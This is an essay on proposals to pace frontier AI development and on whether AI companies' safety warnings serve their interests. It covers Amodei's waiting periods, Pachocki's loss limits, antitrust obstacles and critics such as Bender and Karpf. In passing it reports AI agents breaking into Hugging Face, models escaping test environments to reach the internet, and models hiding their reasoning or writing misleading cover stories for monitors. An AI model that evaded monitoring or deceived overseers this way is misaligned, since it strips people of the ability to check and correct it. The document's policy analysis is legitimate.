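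| Slow down together | Extra time makes AI safer, and enough rivals will slow down too | A rival that carries on, or research that gains little from the time |
| Build defences and institutions without slowing AI | Governments will see the danger in time and act on it | Danger that arrives with little warning |
| Press on | Rivals will not slow down, and their winning would be worse than the risks of haste | An agreement that each side can check |

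### Stopping, or preparing without stopping

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, wants governments to forbid the development of superintelligence until someone can do it safely. Supporters of an international ban think a race to superintelligence would be worse than a ban. They admit that a ban would mean giving up useful AI, end the United States' lead, and hurt companies and financial markets, and that inspections might leak secrets.

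Engineers usually make a technology safe by building it, watching it fail and fixing it. Supporters of a ban doubt that this will work for a system more capable than its makers, because people could not fix a system after permanently losing control of it. But it would be hard to decide when to end a ban. Researchers could not test safety methods on advanced systems that nobody was allowed to build, so they might never get the evidence needed to lift the ban. They could study existing models in the meantime, but it is uncertain how much they would learn about much stronger ones.

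In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) dispute the assumption that safer development has to be slower. They would avoid heavy regulation for now while building the government's ability to regulate competently if the need becomes clear. This approach is sensible for any danger that grows gradually. It works less well if the first clear sign of danger is the disaster itself, or if officials need two years to respond to a technology that changes every few months.

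### The 2023 letter and what has changed

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking developers to stop training models more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. Elon Musk signed it, and in July he announced his own AI company, xAI.

Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. The models of that year could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. Studying them to prevent misbehaviour seemed to him like studying human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria". Today's models misbehave in ways researchers can study, and he believes that even one or two extra years before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

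This is a good answer for laboratory research, and it fits Bostrom's argument that a pause is most useful once there is an advanced system to test. It is weaker for institutions, because governments could have spent 2023 training inspectors and drafting laws, and Amodei is now asking them to do both quickly.

Two developments changed his mind. One was the attack on Hugging Face. The other was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He responded with a proposal for pacing, which means that companies keep training models but take enough time to make them safe, while outsiders confirm that they have done so. The plan has three steps:

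- **Embedded evaluators:** outside experts get access like an employee's, check that a company keeps its safety commitments, and examine its training methods as well as its finished models.
- **Democratic coordination:** companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law stands in the way.
- **Global coordination:** democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

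Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Amodei reported in *Part 2* that it had begun working with them by late November.

### From an essay to a draft law

In *Part 2*, published on November 30, Amodei set out five principles for legislation. Parekh (2026), in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, summarises them as follows:

- Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using one internally, and disclose serious incidents.
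- Government agencies, or third parties they license, would test models and could block a training run as well as a release.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies, as bank supervisors do.
- Companies would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
- Developers could not train or deploy models above certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety and security.

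In September Amodei also considered limiting the computing power that companies spend on capability research. Parekh (2026) explains in *Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* that Amodei now prefers thresholds because they reward a company for making its models safer. The drawback is that inspectors can count chips much more easily than they can measure what a model can do. Parekh notes that testing and thresholds together would come close to a licence to train AI.

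The waiting period is the most novel proposal. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amodei suggests the law might require 60 to 90 days, but that Anthropic is trying only 14. If a company takes six months to produce each new generation, a 14-day wait lengthens the cycle by at most about 8%.

The wait would matter more if AI began improving itself very quickly. Even if training were instant, a 14-day wait would limit a chain of models, each helping to build the next, to 26 generations a year, and a wait of 60 to 90 days would limit it to between four and six. The rule is therefore a small burden today and mainly restrains the runaway process that Amodei fears. A company could still weaken the rule by advancing in steps too small to count as significant.

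During the 14 days, Anthropic may use the new model for safety and security work, which requires distinguishing safety research from capability research. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has observed that progress on the two has generally been closely linked. For example, a better way of getting models to follow instructions makes them safer but also more useful for building the next model.

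Anthropic took other steps on its own, which Amodei describes as experiments rather than permanent commitments:

- It delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks.
- It moved dozens of technical staff from capability work to safety and security, and is now moving more than 100 others.
- It confined its most sensitive models to restricted computers, and found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its own systems.
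- It paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters for misuse improve.

*Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that "a six-week delay is very substantial." His reason is that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But he also thinks extra years would greatly reduce the risk, and six weeks is only about a ninth of one year.

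### OpenAI's chief scientist and the search for a limit

Pachocki called for slowdowns six days before Amodei did. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) argues that no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed "for much longer". He uses "alignment" mainly to mean getting a model to hold good values and apply them in situations unlike those in its training.

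He describes two common methods for making a model behave well. Developers can reward good behaviour directly, but the model may not extend the lesson to new cases. For instance, the agents that attacked Hugging Face avoided manipulating people but still broke into computers. Developers can also build on the good behaviour a model has learned from its training text. But if they then train it hard enough on very difficult tasks, it may learn to distort its good-sounding reasoning to reach the goal.

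Because neither method is reliable, developers need to be able to tell when one has failed. OpenAI has relied mainly on reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out while working. The company tries not to reward or punish that reasoning, so that training gives the model no direct incentive to hide anything in it. Pachocki warns that this monitoring is becoming less dependable. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, and developers have to supervise those messages. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and can solve more problems without writing any of it down.

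Pachocki thinks the best argument for building smarter models quickly is defence, because people will need powerful, well-aligned AI to secure infrastructure and stop rogue agents as they act. He adds that this must not become "an excuse for recklessness". The argument supports developing defensive systems, but it doesn't show that speed helps on balance, since the same advances also strengthen attackers and make models harder to monitor.

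OpenAI directs its research towards recursive self-improvement because Pachocki believes that is the only way to stay at the frontier. He says this doesn't mean he considers greatly accelerating AI research the right choice for the field as a whole. These views are consistent, but a company that acts on them makes the collective problem worse while it waits for someone to solve it. Pachocki proposes turning voluntary safety frameworks into widely mandated standards enforced by auditors, governments or international bodies.

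In November he proposed a way to measure where companies should stop. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next fragment of a text. At a perplexity of 2, the model is about as uncertain as if it had two equally likely options. OpenAI tracks the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), the loss on OpenAI's private test code was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and models began solving open mathematical problems once it reached about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, the perplexities were about 2.7 and 2.1.

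Pachocki expects further transformative abilities to appear when a model's loss falls to about 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know which ones. He wants companies to agree not to cross a first limit until they reach a concrete milestone in monitoring, such as a successor to reading chains of thought.

Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that comparing companies by loss per fragment is misleading because their systems divide text differently, with Anthropic's using many more fragments per word. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total loss of 76. If one company's system divides the passage into 100 fragments and the other's into 115, their losses per fragment are 0.76 and 0.66, so only the second appears to have crossed a limit of 0.68. Measuring loss per character would fix this, but the companies would also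 have to test their models on the same text and keep it out of their training data.

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, raised a more serious objection on December 4. Two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capability because of later training. Kaplan argued that if companies limited only pretraining, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. But Pachocki had proposed limits based on perplexity "and other measurements", so Kaplan's figures are a reason to choose those other measurements carefully rather than give up on a common limit.

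OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made a broader proposal on November 30, a few hours after Amodei's essay appeared. Their *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, with the limits rising as safeguards improve. Parekh points out that they name no government role, waiting period or means of enforcement. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, notes that Altman runs one of the few companies able to act on that concern.

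### Dissent inside the companies

Some employees think their leaders' proposals fall short. Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic's pretraining team on September 8. He accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives", as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026). His main concern was recursive self-improvement, which he expected to produce superhuman systems able to "hack anything" and acquire real power. In November he spoke at a protest outside Anthropic's headquarters, where more than 100 people called for a ban on recursive self-improvement.

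Coxon left two months before he would have received his shares, according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026). That makes it hard to dismiss his warning as an attempt to raise the company's value. Giving up the shares doesn't show that his forecast is right, but he had worked on the models in question.

Employees who have stayed are worried too. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, wrote in September that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published on November 24, drew on more than two dozen sources to report that many employees at both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. In tests, the models had been difficult or impossible to contain. Some had hidden their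 reasoning or written a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Some employees think researchers can fix this, while others want to stop training new models entirely.

The sources are anonymous, and two dozen people are too few to show how common the view is at companies with thousands of employees. But their account of hidden reasoning matches what Pachocki wrote under his own name.

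Staff were also debating whether to keep the strongest models for internal use. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The Hugging Face attack supports this, since the model OpenAI holds mainly responsible was never meant for release. A company that stopped releasing models but kept using them to build better ones would reduce misuse by the public but not the risk of losing control. It would also have the most powerful AI to itself.

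A much larger group has made a more modest request. In *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that both companies endorsed, 1,224 employees of frontier developers urged the US government to support international work on ways to control the pace of automated AI research, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The statement asks for the ability to slow down, which even someone who opposes slowing down today might want. It doesn't call for a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes.

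### Washington, China and the limits of a lead

The American government has been wary of slowing down. In May 2025 Vice President JD Vance told the *New York Times* that China might carry on if the United States paused. Parekh reports that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis supported Amodei's September proposal within hours, but that Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, disagreed and Washington called it a hoax. Someone can accept all three claims and still oppose a pause for fear that China would carry on, but calling the danger a hoax means rejecting the claim of catastrophic harm.

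Amodei wants to slow AI development enough to gain an extra year or two, but by his own account American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China. If only democracies slowed down and China kept its present pace, they would lose most or all of their lead before gaining that time. Amodei therefore wants an agreement with the Chinese government and tighter export controls on chips, which could slow China down. Slower progress by American companies would also give Chinese developers less to copy, though nobody knows how much that would delay them.

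An agreement with China would need verification. Inspectors can find large datacentres, but that wouldn't show whether anyone inside was breaking a promise not to use a model for certain research. Embedded evaluators could check this in San Francisco, but no one has arranged for them to work in Beijing. The US and Chinese governments have taken a small step towards cooperation with a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed.

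Congress could act on American companies without waiting for China. Democrats will control both houses from January 2027, but Londono (2026) points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that any bill would have to survive a veto by a president whose administration prefers light regulation. States may act sooner. California's attorney general and a state senator have introduced a bill with AI "speed limits" (CBS News, *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails*).

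### The antitrust problem

Companies that want to slow down together also face competition law. Antitrust rules generally forbid rivals to agree to produce less, because customers then tend to pay more for worse products. An agreement to pause training closely resembles this, whatever its motive. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, June 2026) warned that the law might prevent a coordinated pause. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) had already described worries inside the companies that working together on safety would attract regulators' attention.

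On September 18 chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, September). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work didn't need to wait for one. Even if the suit fails, it gives company lawyers a reason to discourage the talks that coordination requires.

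*Coordinated Pausing*, an older proposal from the Centre for the Governance of AI, offers four ways to organise a pause:

- developers stop voluntarily under public pressure;
- they agree with one another to stop under certain conditions;
- they all use one auditor and stop if any model fails its tests; or
- the law requires tests, and requires developers to pause if they find dangerous capabilities.

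An agreement between developers carries the greatest antitrust risk, whether or not it includes a shared auditor. A legal requirement largely avoids that risk, because each company would be obeying the government instead of making a deal with its rivals. The antitrust problem therefore strengthens the case for the kind of legislation Amodei wants, but it is a weak excuse for a company that could slow down on its own.

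### Who should set the pace

Dave Karpf, who has long analysed the manifestos of technology executives, thinks Amodei is sincere but should not be the one to design the rules. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues that Amodei's proposals all suit Anthropic and that the company can revise them whenever they get in its way. Anthropic's interests may explain why Amodei makes these proposals, but they don't determine whether the proposals would work.

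Karpf's best argument is against Amodei's comparison of the evaluators to the supervisors who sit inside banks. The government requires banks to accept those supervisors and can impose enormous fines, but an evaluator whom Anthropic invites has no such backing. If the evaluators earn as much as Anthropic's staff, the money will probably come from people with a stake in the company. If they earn a fifth as much, Karpf expects them to apply for jobs there. He compares the arrangement to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen auditing the energy company Enron before Enron collapsed.

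The outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack suggests that invited evaluators can be useful, even though OpenAI set the limits of the investigation. Still, evaluators who can report a problem but can't demand more records or stop a training run don't have the powers of a regulator.

Amodei's November proposals partly address this criticism because they would give evaluators a legal basis and let an agency block training, but they don't specify who would write the details. Karpf would rely more on existing authorities, and cites Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who thinks the commission could do far more to hold AI companies liable for harm. Liability gives companies a reason to be careful without asking them to design their own rules. But it is much less useful against a catastrophe that would bankrupt the company responsible or leave nobody to sue it.

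### Promises that depend on everyone else

Several of the companies' proposals take effect only if rivals join in. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that Altman told staff in September that OpenAI might join a voluntary pause alongside its competitors. Pachocki's common limits would likewise depend on agreement among the developers they bind.

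A promise to slow down only if every company agrees has no effect if even one refuses. Suppose each company independently has an 80% chance of agreeing. Four companies would all agree about 41% of the time, and ten only about 11% of the time. Every company could truthfully say it was willing to slow down without having to do anything differently. A promise to slow down once companies with most of the world's advanced computing power have agreed would be more likely to take effect and harder to use as an excuse for inaction.

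Conditional promises can still change behaviour when each company would prefer to hold back if it could trust the others to do the same, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model at moderate levels of danger. But to change what rivals expect, a company has to say what it will stop doing, how others can check, and when the promise takes effect. A rival that rejected such a specific offer would at least have to explain why.

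In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a safety-conscious project with compatible values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". The promise leaves too much open because OpenAI itself decides whether a rival qualifies, and it has kept competing with Anthropic.

### What the companies have released since September

In August, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI had paused frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. The company launched GPT-6 Astra early the next month, and Pachocki published his essay within days. OpenAI later said it had paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost". *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) attributes the September pause to an internal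 model that got around security measures to reach the internet. The two accounts may describe one pause or two. OpenAI was selling another model, GPT-6.2, before the end of the year.

Anthropic also released new models in September, the month of Amodei's first essay, and two more in November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*). It therefore already had a new model on the market when it paused general releases (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

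Releases are an imperfect test of sincerity because a model that goes on sale in November may have finished most of its training before September. When a company starts its next training run is a better test, and both OpenAI and Anthropic report voluntarily delaying theirs. Unlike promises that depend on rivals, those delays slowed the companies down whether or not anyone else delayed too. But outsiders don't know how long OpenAI's pause lasted or how far along its models were, and Anthropic's delay hasn't ended. Anthropic has said it could extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with the model's safety and security by January.

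## Whether the warnings serve the companies' interests

A delay costs a company money, but the warning that comes with it may bring some in. Critics who distrust the companies' warnings make four different charges:

- The warnings advertise how powerful the companies' products are.
- They distract people from the harm AI already does.
- They help the companies win rules that hurt their rivals, a practice called regulatory capture.
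- The companies believe the warnings but behave as if they didn't.

Critics often combine these charges, even though people who call the warnings a sales pitch usually think the danger is exaggerated, and people who accuse the companies of ignoring their own warnings usually think it is real. Each charge also needs its own evidence. A company that gave up large profits for safety would have answered the charge that it ignores its own warnings, but those warnings could still distract people.

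### Fear as advertising

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, told the BBC that the companies' alarms belong to a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power", according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026). If she is right, warnings may sell a model better than praise does, because customers discount a company's claim that its model is brilliant but may believe a company that seems frightened by it.

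OpenAI faced this charge more than a year before it had a product to sell. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, but released only a version less than a tenth that size because it feared people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news and spam. Some researchers called this a publicity stunt. OpenAI released larger versions in stages, and the full model in November, after seeing no strong evidence of misuse. The alarm looks excessive now that people can run far better models on a laptop, although machine-written spam did become common once models improved.

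Dario Amodei worked on GPT-2 at OpenAI before he left to help found Anthropic. Seven years after GPT-2, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, accused it of "fear-based marketing", which he said was probably the most effective way to justify keeping AI in the hands of a few "trustworthy people". Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos* also quotes him comparing this to a company announcing that it has built a bomb, then offering to sell selected customers a shelter for $100 million.

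The comparison implies that the partners were paying Anthropic, but Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in free use. Free use can also win customers. Altman conceded that some of the safety concerns were real, and OpenAI later placed similar limits on its own Astra model.

Anthropic also had better evidence for its warning than OpenAI had in 2019. OpenAI was guessing how people might misuse GPT-2, whereas Anthropic could point to working exploits and to flaws that maintainers confirmed and repaired. Bender's word "unsubstantiated" no longer fits claims about hacking, though it still fits some predictions about jobs and timelines. But a true warning can still promote the company that issues it, and withholding Mythos Preview brought Anthropic enormous publicity.

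### Warnings before the share offerings

The charge became more pointed when the companies prepared to sell shares to the public. On June 1 Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially filed a draft registration statement, the first formal step toward a public offering. Isidore (2026) reported in *Anthropic warns that AI could soon escape human control* that within days the company was warning that the industry needed a "brake pedal" in case AI systems began to develop themselves without people. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) noted that three American companies might go public that year at more than $1 trillion each, which no company had ever done on an American exchange.

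By late September the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were giving similar warnings in essays and at the United Nations. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, asked what they had to gain. Experts, analysts and former government evaluators said the companies seemed to want public favour and a chance to set the terms of their own safety rules. An Anthropic spokesperson said the company had been calling for regulation for several years. OpenAI's spokesperson said it had recently paused training of its most advanced models.

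The dates alone prove little, because Amodei also published a long warning in January, before the filing, and Anthropic warns so often that almost any filing date would have fallen near a warning. Anthropic's actions after the sale are a better test. Its shares began trading on November 19, according to Digital Journal's *‘We don’t want to die’* (2026). Eleven days later, Amodei proposed legal limits on AI development and announced a delay to Anthropic's next model. A company that gave warnings only to sell shares would have had little reason to do this, though Anthropic's founders and staff still benefit from a high share price after the first day of trading.

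*Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors its positions on AI safety might lead to investigations, selective enforcement, and worse treatment in government contracts or visa decisions for its staff. The company listed these business risks in its registration statement, which became public on October 26, and expects to continue its political advocacy anyway. Lawyers include even unlikely risks in such documents, partly to protect the company from lawsuits, so the passage is weak evidence that the warnings are sincere. But it does show that Anthropic expected them to harm the company as well as benefit it.

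### Attention to present harms

Bender also complains that the companies tell people to "look over here" so that they will ignore environmental damage and the exploitation of workers. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, has argued since 2023 that talk of extinction draws attention away from people already hurt by surveillance and automated decisions. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that existential risk was again overshadowing present dangers, such as the military use of AI.

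Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group, thinks Anthropic has focused too much on distant catastrophes since its first safety policy. The company already has to deal with misuse of its model. AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector* mentions that criminals have used Claude for fraud and to steal data from the Mexican government.

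*How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) contrasts AI companies with tobacco companies. In December 1953, the heads of several American cigarette companies met in New York and decided to answer evidence against smoking by asking for more research. AI executives instead volunteer warnings about dangers that nobody has yet seen. Kayser-Bril notes that American and European policy papers from 2016 and 2021 did not list the collapse of society among AI's risks. In September 2023, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen repeated the extinction warning that Altman and Amodei had signed, and seconds later praised the companies' voluntary rules. She has since pushed to weaken much of the EU's AI Act.

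Kayser-Bril doubts that executives planned this together and thinks it more likely that they noticed the story was effective and used it. But the order of events doesn't show that talk of extinction weakened the law, because European officials also feared that strict rules would make their companies fall behind American and Chinese ones.

The fullest analysis of this argument is by Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. They collected versions from the press and reconstructed a formal argument, in which talk of extinction supposedly

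- increases hype and investment;
- lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they ask to regulate themselves;
- helps companies keep public discussion on the future; and
- leads politicians to write laws for future AI instead of present AI.

On this argument, talk of extinction distracts from real harm if it has these effects. For each effect, they ask whether it happens, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would draw attention from present harms. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than talk of extinction. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on current problems such as deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. They conclude that the distraction argument is largely unsupported, though they allow for some trade-offs. For instance, removing bias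 from training data might do little to prevent extinction.

The paper has its own limits. It reconstructs the critics' argument from popular articles, so some critics may have a better one. It relies heavily on a single 2023 analysis for its claim that attention to present harms has held up. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about extinction risk. Newsom's decisions don't show what California would have done about present harms if nobody had mentioned extinction.

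Like Kayser-Bril, Swoboda and colleagues observe that industries usually play down their dangers, but they draw the opposite conclusion. They think exaggerating the dangers would be a risky strategy, because frightened voters and officials are likely to want more regulation now. California and New York have since adopted laws on frontier AI, which suggests that Swoboda and colleagues are right.

Another way to look for distraction is to count words. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo, 2026) examined 424 articles from OpenAI's website and 30 research publications, dating from December 2015 to July 2025. Only 16 of the web articles, or 3.8%, contained "ethics" or a related word. The contrast between ethics terms and safety terms was greatest in 2024.

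| Word on OpenAI's website | 2019 | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe or safety | 121 | 64 | 687 |
| Risk | 19 | 45 | 386 |
| Responsible | 8 | 5 | 28 |
| Ethics | 2 | 0 | 7 |

Of the 52 research articles OpenAI had labelled "Ethics & Safety", only seven used the word "ethics" in the text. Its research publications used such words more often, in 31 of 180. The researchers conclude that OpenAI mostly avoids the vocabulary of academic ethics, which emphasises justice and rights, and connect this with "ethics-washing", the use of ethical language to protect a reputation.

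These numbers show that OpenAI prefers certain words, but not that it neglects present harms. An article on child safety adds to the count for "safety" even though it concerns a present harm. The yearly totals also rise when a company publishes more. Because the study covers only OpenAI, it can't show whether a company that never warned about extinction would have written more about ethics.

### Rules that hurt rivals

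In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* also quotes his claim that the company was mainly responsible for a "frenzy" of state regulation that was damaging start-ups.

Regulation can favour large companies because much of its cost is fixed. If testing and paperwork cost $5 million a year, a company with revenue of $10 billion could easily afford them, while a start-up with revenue of $3 million would probably have to close. In 2023 Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, accused Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of lobbying for regulation that would favour their own companies. LeCun also had an interest in the dispute. He worked for Meta, which let people download its models, so rules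 that made developers control who uses a model would have hurt Meta more than its rivals.

Amodei (2025), in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, answered that his company believed in "speaking honestly about risks and benefits". The details of California's SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed, are a better defence. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Backs SB 53*, the law applies only to companies with revenue above $500 million whose models needed huge amounts of computing power, so it would cost the start-up in the example above nothing.

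That is a good answer to Sacks's complaint about start-ups, but it doesn't remove every suspicion. SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, which Anthropic was already doing, so the law burdened Anthropic less than it would a competitor without one. The company has since pressed states to go beyond such transparency rules. The licence-like system that Amodei proposed in November 2026 would need closer scrutiny, because licensing is a well-known way to keep newcomers out.

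Companies can also lobby against rules like those they praise in public. Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) says that Anthropic refused to support an earlier California safety bill until legislators had removed key provisions. That bill was SB 1047, which addressed catastrophic risk and which Newsom vetoed. The institute adds that in October 2026 experts criticised a leaked Anthropic draft bill because it would weaken the states' own efforts.

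OpenAI's record is more open to this criticism. In May 2023 Altman told the US Senate that an agency should license powerful models. In August 2024 his company opposed California's SB 1047, saying that such rules should come from the federal government. Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the state's frontier AI law, has accused OpenAI of working against the regulation that its leaders request. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, helped fund a political group that tried to defeat Bores when he ran for Congress. Few legislators will distinguish Brockman's donation from company policy, although he gave his own money and the donation doesn't prove what that policy was.

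A company can also gain influence without lobbying, if officials come to believe that only its leaders understand the technology. Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, looked for signs of this in Altman's "The Intelligence Age" and Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*. Barkett read the two essays closely and found four rhetorical moves in both:

- **Self-exemption:** the writer denies being a prophet and then makes prophecies.
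- **Teleological naturalization:** the arrival of AGI appears as the next stage of history, when it is really something people choose to build.
- **Qualified acknowledgment:** the writer concedes real risks but fits them into a hopeful story.
- **Implicit indispensability:** the company seems necessary to the good future, though the essay never presents it as a business.

Barkett argues that rivals had good reason to sound different, so the similarity probably comes partly from the companies' shared position. Barkett also argues that such essays help create the role of trusted guide to the future, which their authors then fill without having to answer to voters. The paper contains no accusation that either man is lying.

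The four moves are easy to recognise, and Altman's remark about "trustworthy people" is a complaint about the last of them. But Barkett chose only two essays, both unusually hopeful, and did not study how readers responded. Barkett allows that imitation or shared market pressure may explain some of the similarity. Shared beliefs may also explain some of it, since the two men had worked together at OpenAI. Comparing the essays with ones by scientists who had nothing to sell would show whether the moves are specific to companies or common among people who expect great change.

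### Conduct that contradicts the warnings

On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, critics of the company published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses Anthropic of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could concentrate power and escape human control. It also accuses the company of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and employees, quietly weakening its safety promises, and lobbying for rules that suit it. It concludes that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company" and calls on people to reject the company's attempt to gather power.

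The Center for AI Safety organised the statement, as Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, reports. Three years earlier the same centre had organised the warning about extinction that Amodei signed. The signatories include

- researchers who fear extinction, such as Max Tegmark and Nate Soares;
- Gary Marcus, a psychologist and longstanding critic of the AI industry's claims;
- the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow, and the Turing Award winner Judea Pearl;
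- the Harvard law professors Lawrence Lessig and Laurence Tribe; and
- Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement for building AI as fast as possible.

In *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart*, Frank (2026) counted about 430 signatures by the evening of November 19. The centre's newsletter reported more than 1,000 by November 24.

Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, said that members of the coalition "disagree on almost everything". The coalition's breadth shows how widely people distrust Anthropic, but it is little evidence of the size of the danger, on which Verdon and Soares hold nearly opposite views. Some signatories also have commercial interests. Thomas Wolf co-founded Hugging Face, which distributes models that compete with Anthropic's, and Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI.

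Anthropic did weaken its safety framework in February, but the accusation that it did so "quietly" is unfair, because the company announced the change and Holden Karnofsky defended it at length. The accusation about racing has better support. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic's registration statement says that Claude writes more than 90% of its own code, and that the company may "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. Tegmark, who chairs the institute, says Anthropic presents this to investors as a competitive advantage while telling the public that it could lead to extinction. But the institute is careless in places. Its announcement quotes a call to "curb Anthropic's political influence" that doesn't appear in the published statement.

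When the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September, Anthropic gave its usual answer to such criticism. It said it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about AI's enormous benefits and unprecedented risks, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. It also said its Responsible Scaling Policy set out when to slow development. This was awkward because seven months earlier Anthropic had removed the policy's general promise to pause.

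Someone can believe that AI is very dangerous and still build it without contradiction. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model shows why a company might join a race that it expects to end badly. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, admits that he isn't sure what is right for a company that thinks it can race more safely than others. But he is sure that such a company must do everything it can "to change the circumstances".

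Soares complains that Amodei fails this test even in interviews. In September the journalist Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether he really believed that AI could kill all humans, and by Soares's account Amodei changed the subject. Amodei's colleague Evan Hubinger has publicly put the risk above 10% within the next decade. The episode supports the charge about conduct but weakens the charge that the warnings are advertising, since an executive using the threat of extinction to sell his product would hardly have avoided the question on television.

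*What could be more topical on the EAF* relays a more concrete accusation, that Anthropic's severance agreements contained concealed clauses that stopped former employees from criticising the company. Anthropic reportedly backed down only after the public had criticised OpenAI for a similar practice. If that account is right, the clauses could have kept the public from hearing the warnings that Anthropic says society needs.

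### Warnings from people with less to gain

Some of the companies' warnings are older than their businesses. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* recalls that in 2015 Altman called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". OpenAI announced its founding that December and released ChatGPT seven years later, so he can't have been advertising the chatbot. But his present warnings could still be calculated, and fear of AI also helped OpenAI recruit its first researchers.

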